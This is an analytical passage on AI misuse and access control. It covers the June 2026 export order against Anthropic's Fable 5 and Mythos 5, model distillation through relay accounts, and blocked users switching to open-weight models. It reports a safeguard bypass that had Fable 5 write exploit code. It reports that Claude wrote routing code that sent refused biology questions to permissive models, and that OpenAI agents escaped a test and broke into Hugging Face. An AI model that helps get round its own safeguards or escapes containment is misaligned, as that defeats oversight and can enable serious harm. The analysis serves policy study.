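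To measure the effect of copying, a laboratory would have to train the same model twice, once with the copied answers and once without. The accused companies could do this but have no reason to publish the result. Their rate of use, nearly three million requests a day through false accounts, is indirect evidence that they found the outputs valuable.

Model copying matters for misuse because a copy may lack the original's safeguards. If a Chinese developer releases such a copy for download, a security agency can run it without an account, and neither Anthropic nor the developer can cut off the agency's access.

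### Why authorised resale also hides the customer

Relays break the vendor's rules, but lawful resale causes some of the same problems. Cloud marketplaces and aggregators, which offer many companies' models through one connection, stand between the vendor and the user. The American advisory says that Chinese companies used both, and that aggregators and cloud services automatically strip out data about the user. According to Anthropic, much of the customer data that Xiaomi fed into Claude came from users of such routing services, including services popular in the United States and Europe.

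Recognising the security agency requires combining the cloud provider's or aggregator's knowledge of who pays with the vendor's knowledge of how its model behaves and what misuse looks like. On Amazon's Bedrock, for example, Anthropic does not receive customers' prompts under the current terms, so its investigators cannot connect requests there with suspicious accounts on its own service. No American rule requires cloud resellers to identify foreign customers, because the Commerce Department never finalised the one it proposed.

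Aggregators also look like relays to the vendor, because both send large volumes of unrelated requests in many languages through a few connections. A lawful aggregator is a registered company with a contract, but its traffic alone may not distinguish it from a relay. If the vendor closes an aggregator's account to stop one customer, it cuts off all the others. The vendor could instead require the aggregator to attach a consistent code to each customer's requests. That would help with an honest aggregator, but a dishonest one could assign its customers new codes.

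Spreading requests across many accounts makes misuse harder to detect. Ten thousand requests from the agency to judge posts by named people would look suspicious from one account. Spread evenly over 5,380 accounts, they would come to fewer than two each, mixed in with homework and programming questions. In one 30-day review, Anthropic found about 35 research projects associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions, which it says routinely use relays. Most of the projects were ordinary civilian science, but some could also have had military uses. Anthropic also traced a Chinese app studio through relay accounts. In two weeks the studio had used Claude to run more than 4,700 invented dating profiles, which talked to at least 25,000 people.

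These discoveries show that a vendor can find some misuse through relays, because it still receives the content of the requests. They are not enough to estimate what proportion it finds.

### What the suppliers changed

Anthropic now tries to identify the organisation behind a group of accounts and close them all at once. It shares technical evidence with other vendors, cloud providers and the authorities. It has also tightened checks on programmes for students, start-ups and security researchers, which fraudsters had exploited, and it bans accounts that fail its identity checks.

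The results so far are mixed. When Anthropic banned nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, the traffic quickly moved to a second group of accounts, some of which also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. Identity checks, which since April 2026 can include a live selfie, have created work for agents who recruit others to pass them. Qian reports that these agents look for recruits in poorer countries in Africa and Latin America. The recruits are then exposed to further fraud in their own names, so the checks put people at risk who are neither the vendor nor the blocked user.

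A vendor can also make its answers less useful to copy. Claude now summarises its reasoning instead of showing it in full, and Fable 5.1 restricts edits to earlier parts of a conversation, which copiers had used to extract the full reasoning. Anthropic says Zhipu gave up trying to copy Fable's hacking skills because the model's safeguards spoiled the results. Zhipu's staff then turned to the older Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model, whose safeguards they considered weaker. According to the American advisory, however, Moonshot obtained a significant amount of data from Fable 5.

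The three agencies also recommend that vendors subtly alter their answers to suspected copiers. This could work better than a ban, because a banned copier knows to switch accounts, while one receiving slightly wrong answers might train on them for weeks. But some innocent customers would also get worse answers, since even a good detector wrongly flags many of them. Unlike customers who are wrongly banned, they would not know to appeal.

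## The June 2026 order closing two models to foreign nationals

Relay services survive because a vendor sees an account and not the person using it. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to keep two models from every foreign national in the world, more than nine-tenths of the population. To block only those people, Anthropic would have had to know who each user was. In *Anthropic's Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI* (Gordon, 2026), Paul Triolo, a partner at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge, says no government had done this before. The episode is therefore the nearest thing to an experiment in excluding users by nationality.

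### Eighteen days

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable 5 is for the general public and has strong safeguards against helping hackers. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for defensive security work.

At 5:21 p.m. Washington time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. From then on, it needed a licence to let foreign nationals anywhere use either model, including its own foreign staff in the United States. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which draws on a copy of the letter seen by Bloomberg. Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026),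 an analysis by the law firm Spencer Fane.

Although the order did not require a general shutdown, Anthropic switched both models off for everyone because it had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time", as it explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). It left its older models running. Even the National Security Agency lost access to Mythos, which it had been testing, according to Politis' *US Curbs on Top AI Models Hand China a Window*.

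| Period | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 to 12 June | The public, where Anthropic sells its models | Glasswing partners |
| 12 to 26 June | Nobody | Nobody |
| 26 to 30 June | Nobody | Listed organisations, including their foreign staff |
| From 1 July | The public, where Anthropic sells its models | Approved US organisations, with talks about adding others |

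### The bypass and the dispute over it

Researchers at Amazon, which sells Claude through its cloud, had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They prompted the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports a more alarming account from the administration, in which Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked the stronger model's full hacking abilities. Officials also complained that Anthropic had not taken the warning seriously, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

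On the day of the order, Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the bypass was narrow and that recalling models for such flaws would stop every developer from releasing anything. It later tested the Amazon findings on eight other models, including the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7, and all eight could produce the same exploit code. More than 80 cybersecurity executives signed a letter calling the threat overstated. But Anthropic's first account was incomplete. The company described the technique as asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws, and did not mention the exploit until 30 June.

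Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told a House committee in July that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks. When asked who had done the analysis, he pointed to the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, S&P Global (2026) reports. Yet researchers at that centre later tested the original and improved safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If so, it is hard to see why the original safeguards justified a recall.

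How much misuse the shutdown prevented depends on who was right about the bypass. If Anthropic was right, the shutdown prevented almost none, because an attacker could have got the same help from a model anyone can download. If the bypass gave access to all of Mythos 5's abilities, attackers lost something they could not easily replace. These models are nearly absent from Anthropic's September threat report, which suggests there was little misuse to prevent, though they had been out for only three days when they were shut down.

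### Whether using a model exports it

Lutnick relied on two powers. One, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other lets BIS tell a single company, in a private "is informed" letter, that it needs a licence because an item may reach military intelligence services in listed countries such as China and Russia. The order went further and covered foreigners in general, including a Canadian hospital. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), there is a factual basis for worrying about those services but no precedent for extending the concern to every foreigner.

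Commerce also had to treat the use of a model as an export. Under the export rules, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* questions whether a reply to a prompt releases either, since the user never sees the model's parameters, design or code. BIS wrote in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release.

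Commerce's best answer is that distillation can extract a model's abilities from its replies alone. Harvard Law Review finds little support for this argument in how the rules treat ordinary software. The rules on releases to foreigners inside the country leave out object code, the form of a program that a machine runs, even though a patient engineer can work back from it to the source code. Anthropic has since described copying campaigns, which are evidence that extraction from a hosted model is a practical danger. But those campaigns took millions of exchanges, so the argument supports a limit on bulk use better than it supports a ban on a single question from one French user.

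Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to have the order set aside. Five days earlier, two Democratic and two Republican members of the House had asked Lutnick whether Commerce had skipped the interagency consultation and public notice that the 2018 Act requires (Rep. Liccardo's office's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026)). At the July hearing, Kessler answered that such letters need no interagency review. Commerce lifted the controls while the suit was pending. Five months later, BIS's rule on rented chips still relied on its old position that remote use is not an export, which is some evidence that its lawyers did not want to base a lasting rule on the theory behind the June order.

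### The terms of the settlement

The government lifted the controls in two steps. On 26 June Lutnick allowed organisations named in an annex, and their foreign employees, to use Mythos 5. He also exempted Anthropic's foreign staff. He could change the annex at any time. On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on standards for releasing current and future models, and report malicious activity.

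Anthropic also trained a new filter, which blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99 percent of cases and passes the blocked requests to the older Opus 4.8. It also blocks more harmless programming requests than before, and customers complained. Foreigners thus regained access to Fable 5, with Anthropic filtering their requests instead of checking who they are, which it could not do.

The duty to report could matter to enforcement abroad. Before, Anthropic chose to tell the authorities about some of the spying it found. Now Lutnick has reserved the right to bring back the licence requirement if Anthropic breaks its commitments, so the company could lose its foreign market if it fails to report. The detailed terms are secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether "malicious activity" includes a friendly government's security agency sorting dissidents' posts. Spencer Fane notes that the settlement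 sets no criteria for reimposing the controls and gives Anthropic no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal.

### Why Anthropic could not separate the users

A vendor can estimate a user's location from a network address and often learn who owns a corporate customer, but neither shows the user's nationality. The order also applied to different people than Anthropic's own regional restriction. It covered a Chinese citizen in Paris, whom Anthropic accepts, but not an American in Shanghai, whom Anthropic excludes.

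Business customers make the problem worse. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warns that the restriction could apply to any internal tool, automated agent or product that passes requests to the model. If an American software company builds Fable 5 into a program with 10,000 users, Anthropic sees one American account, and only the software company could ask each user for a passport.

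The threat of penalties meant the supplier could not rely on a hurried check to block only foreign nationals. If a million foreigners used the model and the check caught 99 percent of them, 10,000 would still get through, each a possible violation. The only way to be sure of complying was to cut off access for everyone.

The episode shows what a vendor can do in an evening. With months to prepare, Anthropic might have separated Americans from foreign nationals more accurately, since OpenAI already asks organisations for government ID before they use some models. But even a perfect passport check would have been badly aimed. Christakis notes in *The Anthropic episode* that the order did not cover an American criminal but shut out a French or British engineer defending a power grid. A hostile state could also gain access through an American person or company without much difficulty. The chip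 smugglers prosecuted in Florida allegedly bought through a local real-estate company.

The shutdown was much faster than any supplier's action against individual offenders. Anthropic took ten days to close the accounts in the Chinese espionage case, and Microsoft acted against Unit 8200 seven weeks after the Guardian's article. Both companies had to work out who had done what. Anthropic could withdraw the two models within hours because it skipped that step, but as a result every innocent customer lost access too.

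### Access by approved list

On the day Lutnick partly reopened Mythos 5, OpenAI introduced GPT-5.6. It had planned a staggered launch but had not expected the government to approve customers individually, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). Only around 20 companies got access at first. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI said it had agreed to the government's request and did not want the process to become the default.

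The public launch followed on 9 July, after further government testing. A White House official denied having approved it, telling Axios that "no such permission is required or granted" (*Scoop: Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6*, 2026). An executive order of 2 June rules out mandatory licences for new models, but Kessler warned at the July hearing that BIS could restrict the spread of a model if its developer ignored the order's voluntary process. After June, a company could reasonably treat a request from Washington almost as an instruction.

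With a list of approved customers, the vendor only has to recognise a few organisations it has already checked. It doesn't have to find the forbidden users among millions, which Anthropic could not do. The letter of 26 June let listed organisations give Mythos 5 to their foreign employees, so within two weeks the government had dropped nationality as the test. An outsider would have to steal a listed customer's credentials or recruit one of its staff. That still happens, but a vendor can watch 20 companies far more easily than the customers of a public service.

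A vendor that sells only to a list of approved customers gives up nearly the whole market. Anthropic described Fable 5 as deployed to hundreds of millions of people, and no vendor could stay in business for long by serving 20 companies. Lists therefore suit a model like Mythos 5, whose special value lies in a dangerous skill that few customers need. They do little against the security agency, which would never apply and could sort posts perfectly well with an older model still on general sale. Approval also doesn't control how customers use the model, so a listed customer could misuse it as easily as an unlisted one.

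Institutions in about 15 countries had received Mythos through Glasswing, according to Gordon. When Mythos 5 became available again, the approved list included only American organisations. After the export controls ended, Anthropic was still negotiating access for its foreign partners.

### Reactions abroad

European politicians called the order proof that Washington had a "kill switch" for AI. Al Carns, a British member of parliament, said the order had suddenly cut off hospitals, companies and researchers from Fable 5 (Nolan, *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble*, 2026). The European Commission said emergency measures "should not be discriminatory against partners" (Bertuzzi, *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*, 2026).

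Austria's state secretary for digitalisation, Alexander Pröll, urged the EU to explore bringing Anthropic to Europe, but did not say whether he meant a subsidiary, local data storage or something looser. An office in Vienna would not have kept access open in June. *Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026), by the French AI and Digital Council, notes that even computing hosted on French soil would not stop an American company from withdrawing its service. Japan suggested it might turn to OpenAI for its cyber-defences, but ten days after Gordon reported this, OpenAI restricted its own new model.

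Most of these reactions were speeches and letters, and the large spending plans predated the order. On 3 June, before Anthropic had released the models, the Commission published its package for technological independence, which aims at about €422 billion of investment over a decade. Its financing was unsettled, and only around a tenth of public cloud contracts would carry a strong requirement for European control. The order may have made such plans easier to pass. In October, Reiners (2026), in *Washington Could Defuse Europe’s “Kill Switch” Fears*, still described the brief shutoff as increasing Europe's desire for its own AI.

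Companies could move faster. Developers told The Information that losing Fable 5 so soon after building on it had increased their interest in open models. Shares in the Chinese developer Z.ai rose more than 30 percent in Hong Kong on the Monday after the order, but the company had also just released an open-weight model, GLM-5.2.

The most detailed figures come from *Quantitative Analysis* (2026), a blog post that tracks traffic on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers access hundreds of models. Anthropic's share of that traffic fell from 20.7 percent in the week it launched Fable 5 to 17.6 percent in the last full week of June. GLM's share rose from zero to 6.7 percent, and the post concludes that GLM took most of what Anthropic lost.

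That conclusion is too strong. Anthropic's share was 19.1 percent in the week before the launch, so it ended the month 1.5 points below its normal level, not three. Because the whole market grew, Anthropic's traffic was more than a fifth higher than before the launch. GLM also started above zero, since the post's daily figures imply a market share of nearly 2 percent for an older GLM model.

The order probably pushed some customers towards open-weight models, but the traffic figures do not show how many. Chinese companies already made the four most-used models on OpenRouter before the order took effect, and Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) attributes the shift to Chinese models mainly to price. OpenRouter's customers choose it partly because it makes switching easy, so they probably move sooner than a bank or a ministry with a long contract. Researchers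 also cannot isolate the effect of exclusion by comparing excluded foreigners with unaffected Americans, because Americans lost Fable 5 too.

### The sovereignty objection

Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, compared AI to electricity and said that whoever controls infrastructure can unplug it. The French council cites the earlier cases of Adobe, which suspended its services in Venezuela in 2019 after an American executive order, and of a French judge at the International Criminal Court, who has lost access to American digital services under US sanctions. The complaint is that customers who broke no rule can lose a service because of a decision in which neither they nor their governments had a say.

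Christakis, a law professor in Grenoble, replies that the order did not target Europe. Reports suggest that the government first asked Anthropic to withdraw the models voluntarily for everyone, including Americans. It had no ready legal means to force this, and export law, the quickest tool available, distinguishes foreigners from Americans. Since American users lost the models too, Christakis thinks the distinction by nationality was a by-product of the law. He also warns Europeans against giving up such models on principle, because their banks and hospitals need them to find security holes before attackers do.

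This argument is convincing about motive, but the dependence remains, as Christakis accepts. A hospital that loses a tool is no better off for learning that Washington was targeting someone else. The damage in June was limited mainly because the models were three days old and Anthropic's other models kept working. An order covering every American model would be far more serious, and nothing in the settlement rules one out.

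A supplier's power to cut off customers can also limit abuse. Microsoft could act against Unit 8200 only because the unit depended on Microsoft's machines, whereas the surveillance platform in Mali survived the loss of Claude because its customer ran the model itself. A country that replaces foreign AI with its own protects its hospitals from a US cutoff, but its dissidents may be less safe, because its security agency would no longer depend on an outside supplier that might object to making lists of them.

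The strength of that argument depends on the reasons for the cut-off. Microsoft acted against one customer over specific conduct, after giving it a chance to explain, whereas Lutnick gave no reasons and shut out people nobody had accused of anything. If suppliers and governments want foreigners to accept cut-offs like Microsoft's, they need some way to bind themselves not to impose ones like Lutnick's. Anthropic asked for a statutory process that is transparent and based on technical facts. Kessler told the House committee that he expected more rules on releasing frontier models, but did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

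## What blocked users switch to

Companies that lost Claude Fable 5 in June could turn to another model within days, and a user banned for misuse can do the same. Criminologists call it displacement when offenders driven out of one place carry on in another. In AI, displacement happens when a blocked user moves to a new account, another supplier or a model on their own machines. It determines the last two factors in the four-factor test, which are whether a cut-off holds and how much of the lost ability the user regains.

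### Traces of switching

The most detailed published case involves virologists. In May 2026 Anthropic's biology filter blocked a grant application for research on making chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, spread more easily and evade immunity. The application seemed to come from civilians, but the work would be done at a military institute. Anthropic traced the request to a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where it does not sell Claude. The platform's developers had already built a fallback that sent a competitor's model the requests that Claude would refuse. Anthropic does not claim that the scientists meant harm.

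Anthropic banned the accounts, helped partners take down the relay networks and warned other AI companies. The operator was back within days. The developer then rewrote the platform to send biology questions directly to more permissive models, and added a test that failed if a forbidden question reached Claude. Claude wrote much of this code because the developer described it as a fix for excessive refusals. The scientists' sensitive questions then went to other suppliers, while Claude continued to edit their research papers.

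Another researcher, who was adapting bird flu viruses to mammals, stayed with Anthropic but had to use weaker models because filters on the stronger ones blocked the work. The researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude Sonnet 4 and later Haiku 4.5. Anthropic estimates that the two models gave limited, mostly clerical help. Anthropic could not see whether the researcher was also asking another company's model.

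Some users divide their work among suppliers before anyone bans them. The Chinese dating-app studio used Claude for its invented personas, a smaller model from another company to suggest replies for its human workers to send, and a third model to make pictures. A ban by any one supplier would have removed one component. The intelligence service in Mali and the Chinese researcher planning attacks on air defences already had models of their own.

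Other users evidently found the substitutes worse, and went to great lengths to reach one particular model. A Russian-speaking criminal attacked about 30 AI companies in four days and tried more than a dozen routes to a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released, but all of the routes failed. The staff of Zhipu (also called Z.ai) could use their own company's GLM models for free, but still ran hundreds of false accounts to reach Claude.

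Vendors' investigations probably understate how many blocked users switch to something else. A banned user who opens a new account may leave traces that an investigator can match, but one who downloads a model and never returns looks the same to the vendor as one who gave up.

### Offers to blocked customers

Chinese suppliers have twice tried to win customers whom American vendors were cutting off. When OpenAI began blocking its API in China in mid-2024, Alibaba encouraged developers to move to its Qwen-plus model with free tokens and low prices. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic blocks Chinese-controlled firms from Claude AI* describes a similar response in September 2025. Within hours of the news of Anthropic's ownership rule, Zhipu released a kit for moving to its GLM-4.5 model. Zhipu promised 20 million free tokens, compatibility with existing Claude workflows and a developer package at a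 fraction of Claude's price.

The offers made switching easy, but neither company said how many customers accepted. The relay trade is evidence that many did not. In 2026, programmers in China were still risking fraud and theft of their code to use Claude, although they could have used GLM or Qwen openly.

Unblocked customers have been switching too. According to Axios, Chinese open-weight models held the top five places by weekly use on OpenRouter by July 2026, and most corporate work does not need the smartest model. Much misuse can also be done with a less capable model.

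### How far open-weight models trail

The usual measure of the gap between closed and open-weight models is how long ago a closed model first did as well as today's best open-weight one. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) applies this measure using a general index of ability. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, and 93 days behind by 3 December because no better open-weight model had appeared. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, came out on 1 December and was almost six months behind. Amazon also sells access to Claude, so a customer it bans from Claude could download Ergo instead.

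Three research bodies have run their own tests of how far open-weight models trail the frontier. Epoch AI, a research group, collects its results in *Open-weight models*. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, tested hacking ability in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and published *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) in July.

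| Who measured | Ability | Open-weight model | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | Amazon Ergo | 6 |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | Leading models since January | 4 on average |
| CAISI, April 2026 | General | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | General | GLM-5.2 | 6 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.2 | 4 |
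| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 |

The estimates differ partly because they use different tests. A developer can tune a model for a public test, or the answers may leak into its training data. On a well-known public set of programming problems, CAISI scored GLM-5.2 at 75 percent and Claude Opus 4.8 at 87. On a private CAISI programming test, the scores were 42 and 61. Popularity is an even less reliable measure of a model's ability. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) was based partly on an Arena popularity ranking that put Moonshot's Kimi K3 above Opus 4.8. Six days later, the two government institutes reported that K3 was far behind the best American models at hacking.

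The gap is not clearly closing. AISI found that it had narrowed from 6–10 months for open-weight models released in most of 2025 to 4–7 months in mid-2026, but Epoch AI's October figure for a newer model is at the top of the later range. Epoch AI's estimate of the general gap was about three months in October 2025 and four the following May. Differences of a month or two may only reflect who released a model last.

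### Huawei's chips

A user who runs an open-weight model needs chips, and Huawei is China's main alternative to Nvidia. In September 2025 Huawei announced that its Ascend 950 would perform a quadrillion 8-bit operations a second. That gives it a total processing performance (TPP) of about 8,000, half that of Nvidia's H100 and a fifth of a GB200 processor's. Huawei compensates by linking more chips together. SemiAnalysis estimated that a Huawei system of 384 older Ascend chips outperformed Nvidia's 72-processor rack in 2025 but used about four times as much electricity.

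Supply was the tighter limit. Kessler told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year and that most or all would stay in China. The largest American cloud companies had bought several times as many from Nvidia the year before. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence analysts think Chinese developers use computing power sparingly, perhaps with some loss of performance, while American developers spend heavily on plentiful Nvidia chips.

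Chip shortages therefore slow the Chinese companies that train new models, which helps keep the gap open. They hardly affect someone who only wants to use a finished model. For example, a security agency that wants to sort dissidents' posts could make up for chips half as fast by running twice as many.

### What the alternatives refuse

In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even when CAISI used publicly known tricks for getting past safeguards. But it never refused any of ten practical tasks that involved turning a known software flaw into a working attack, so an attacker who leaves out the motive would get help. GLM-5.2 also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models, though less often than other Chinese ones.

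DeepSeek V4 Pro occasionally refused AISI's hacking tasks but complied when testers repeated the request a few times. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks in the joint tests by the British and American institutes. A user who runs an open-weight model privately can also retrain it not to refuse.

Chinese models also censor political content, which is separate from preventing harm. CAISI found Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking heavily censored in Chinese but relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic. A security agency using the model to sort Arabic posts would encounter little of this censorship.

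Z.ai has become more cautious. It trained GLM-5.3 for security work and announced in August 2026 that it would hold back the weights for about two weeks to strengthen the model's safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Baptista and Chen report that only verified users would get its most sensitive hacking functions, and quote an analyst who knew of no earlier case of a Chinese lab publicly delaying open weights for safety reasons. But Z.ai's access rules apply only to its own service, so a user with a copy of the model does not need the company's approval. By October, GLM-5.3 was the leading open-weight model in Epoch AI's hacking comparison.

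### Propaganda and intrusion

Writing short propaganda posts takes so little skill that almost any recent model can do it. The Kenyan operator whom Anthropic banned had Claude turn prepared topics into batches of 50 posts. Zhipu's free allowance in 2025 would have covered more than 300,000 such posts at 60 tokens each, not counting the instructions. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a home computer match the best models from a year or less earlier. A propagandist can now run a better model at home than the ChatGPT that the Iranian operation STORM-2035 used in 2024.

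The fake news from Bangladesh, the French agency's rewritten articles, the posts about American data centres and most sorting of posts are all at this end of the range. A banned user of this kind loses little more than the afternoon it takes to set up a replacement.

AISI built a practice network to test whether models can break into a company's network without human help. The attack is a chain of 32 steps, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. Within a fixed token budget, GLM-5.2 reached step 11 on average. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 reached step 17 and the best American models 28.5. K3 finished the whole chain in one of ten attempts, while the two strongest closed models finished it in six and seven. The network had no defenders, so a real one would be harder to break into.

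The Chinese espionage campaign of 2025 belongs near this end, as does the Chinese student team that had Claude search security products for unknown flaws around the clock. DeepSeek V4 Pro, which came out in April 2026, did worse on AISI's practice network than Claude Sonnet 4.5, then seven months old. GLM-5.2 did better than Sonnet 4.5 in June. Judging by the models AISI tested, a group that lost Sonnet 4.5 in autumn 2025 would have waited about nine months for an open-weight model as good at this kind of attack. Nine months is an upper limit, because the group could have switched to another American vendor sooner.

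Someone banned today from an older model has a shorter wait for a comparable replacement. The intruders in Anthropic's September 2026 report used Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, and GLM-5.2 already matched Opus 4.6 on AISI's shorter hacking tasks. The institutes tested the American models with their outer safeguards switched off, but the public gets Fable 5 with its filters on, so an attacker may get more help from a weaker model that never refuses.

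Once an open-weight model is good enough for a task, it no longer matters that it is months behind the leading models. In October Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned the security fixes in six Firefox releases into working attacks before the fixes reached users, at roughly $1,000 per release.

Much of the surveillance and weapons work falls in between, because it consisted of writing software. On CAISI's private programming test, GLM-5.2 scored about two-thirds as high as Opus 4.8. So if a consultant like the one in Mali had been forced to switch last summer, he or she would probably have finished the platform, but with more errors and work.

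### Whether refusal buys time

AISI argues that the gap matters mainly because it gives defenders time to prepare. While only closed models have a dangerous ability, their vendors can offer it first to people who fix security holes, as Anthropic did with Mythos. Four to seven months is enough time to repair many known flaws if someone does the work.

People disagree about whether attackers or defenders use the time better. Open weights also help defenders. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. A critic named Papadatos replies in the same article that a ransomware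 gang can change tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. This is convincing for hospitals, but it also means a few months' warning does them limited good.

The delay from one vendor's refusal also lasts only as long as every comparable closed vendor refuses. Zhipu's staff switched models in response to Fable's safeguards, and the virologists' platform likewise needed only one permissive supplier.

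The claim that refusal raises costs is weaker if it refers to money. AISI estimated that a full run at its practice network would cost about $85 with Claude Opus, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro at list prices. Blocked users who switch models instead face more failed attempts. This matters against a network with working alarms, where an attacker who needs ten tries has many more chances of being caught than one who needs two.

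### Whether refusal strengthens rivals

Opponents of refusing service say it sends customers to suppliers with weaker safeguards. This is plausible for regional restrictions, which exclude whole markets, but not for bans on individuals, because a few thousand propagandists and police analysts would add almost nothing to Z.ai's income.

Even for regional restrictions, Z.ai's accounts give the claim little support. CAISI reports that the company's revenue reached $105 million in 2025 and had doubled every year since 2022. Revenue was already doubling each year before OpenAI's block in 2024, and its growth did not visibly speed up afterwards. Annual figures could hide a smaller effect, and Anthropic's rule was in force for only the last four months of 2025.

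American chip controls may have influenced Chinese developers more. DW reports that the developers responded by concentrating on open models built on "good enough" technology. Blocked users can download these models. But the developers might have published their weights anyway, as a cheap way to win customers abroad.

Selling to everyone could also help rivals by giving them more to copy. The security firm Graphistry suspected that GLM-5.2 was distilled from GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). Z.ai did not comment. If the suspicion is right, Z.ai benefited more from access to American models than from being excluded from them.

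The complaint about weaker safeguards is better supported, at least for biology and attack software. For surveillance, suppliers differ in whom they are willing to refuse. China's 2023 rules on generative AI require providers to act against users who break the law, keep records and report them to the authorities. But those rules do not help the people being watched when the user is a Chinese police unit. Anthropic closed the account of one such unit.

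### Losing sight of the user

A vendor that refuses a request may also stop learning about it. The virologists' platform is the clearest example. After the ban, Anthropic could still see the developer's code and the edited papers, which showed that the research had gone beyond a funding proposal. But it no longer received the questions that had first caused concern.

Another vendor may detect a blocked user's activity, as Anthropic did with the Kenyan operation after a tip from OpenAI. This only works if the user stays with companies that share tips. Z.ai and DeepSeek have no published arrangement for exchanging tips with American vendors, and no vendor can monitor the use of a self-hosted model.

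The loss is a reason to watch some accounts longer before closing them, but each extra week of watching the Chinese police unit would have given the police seven more daily reports.
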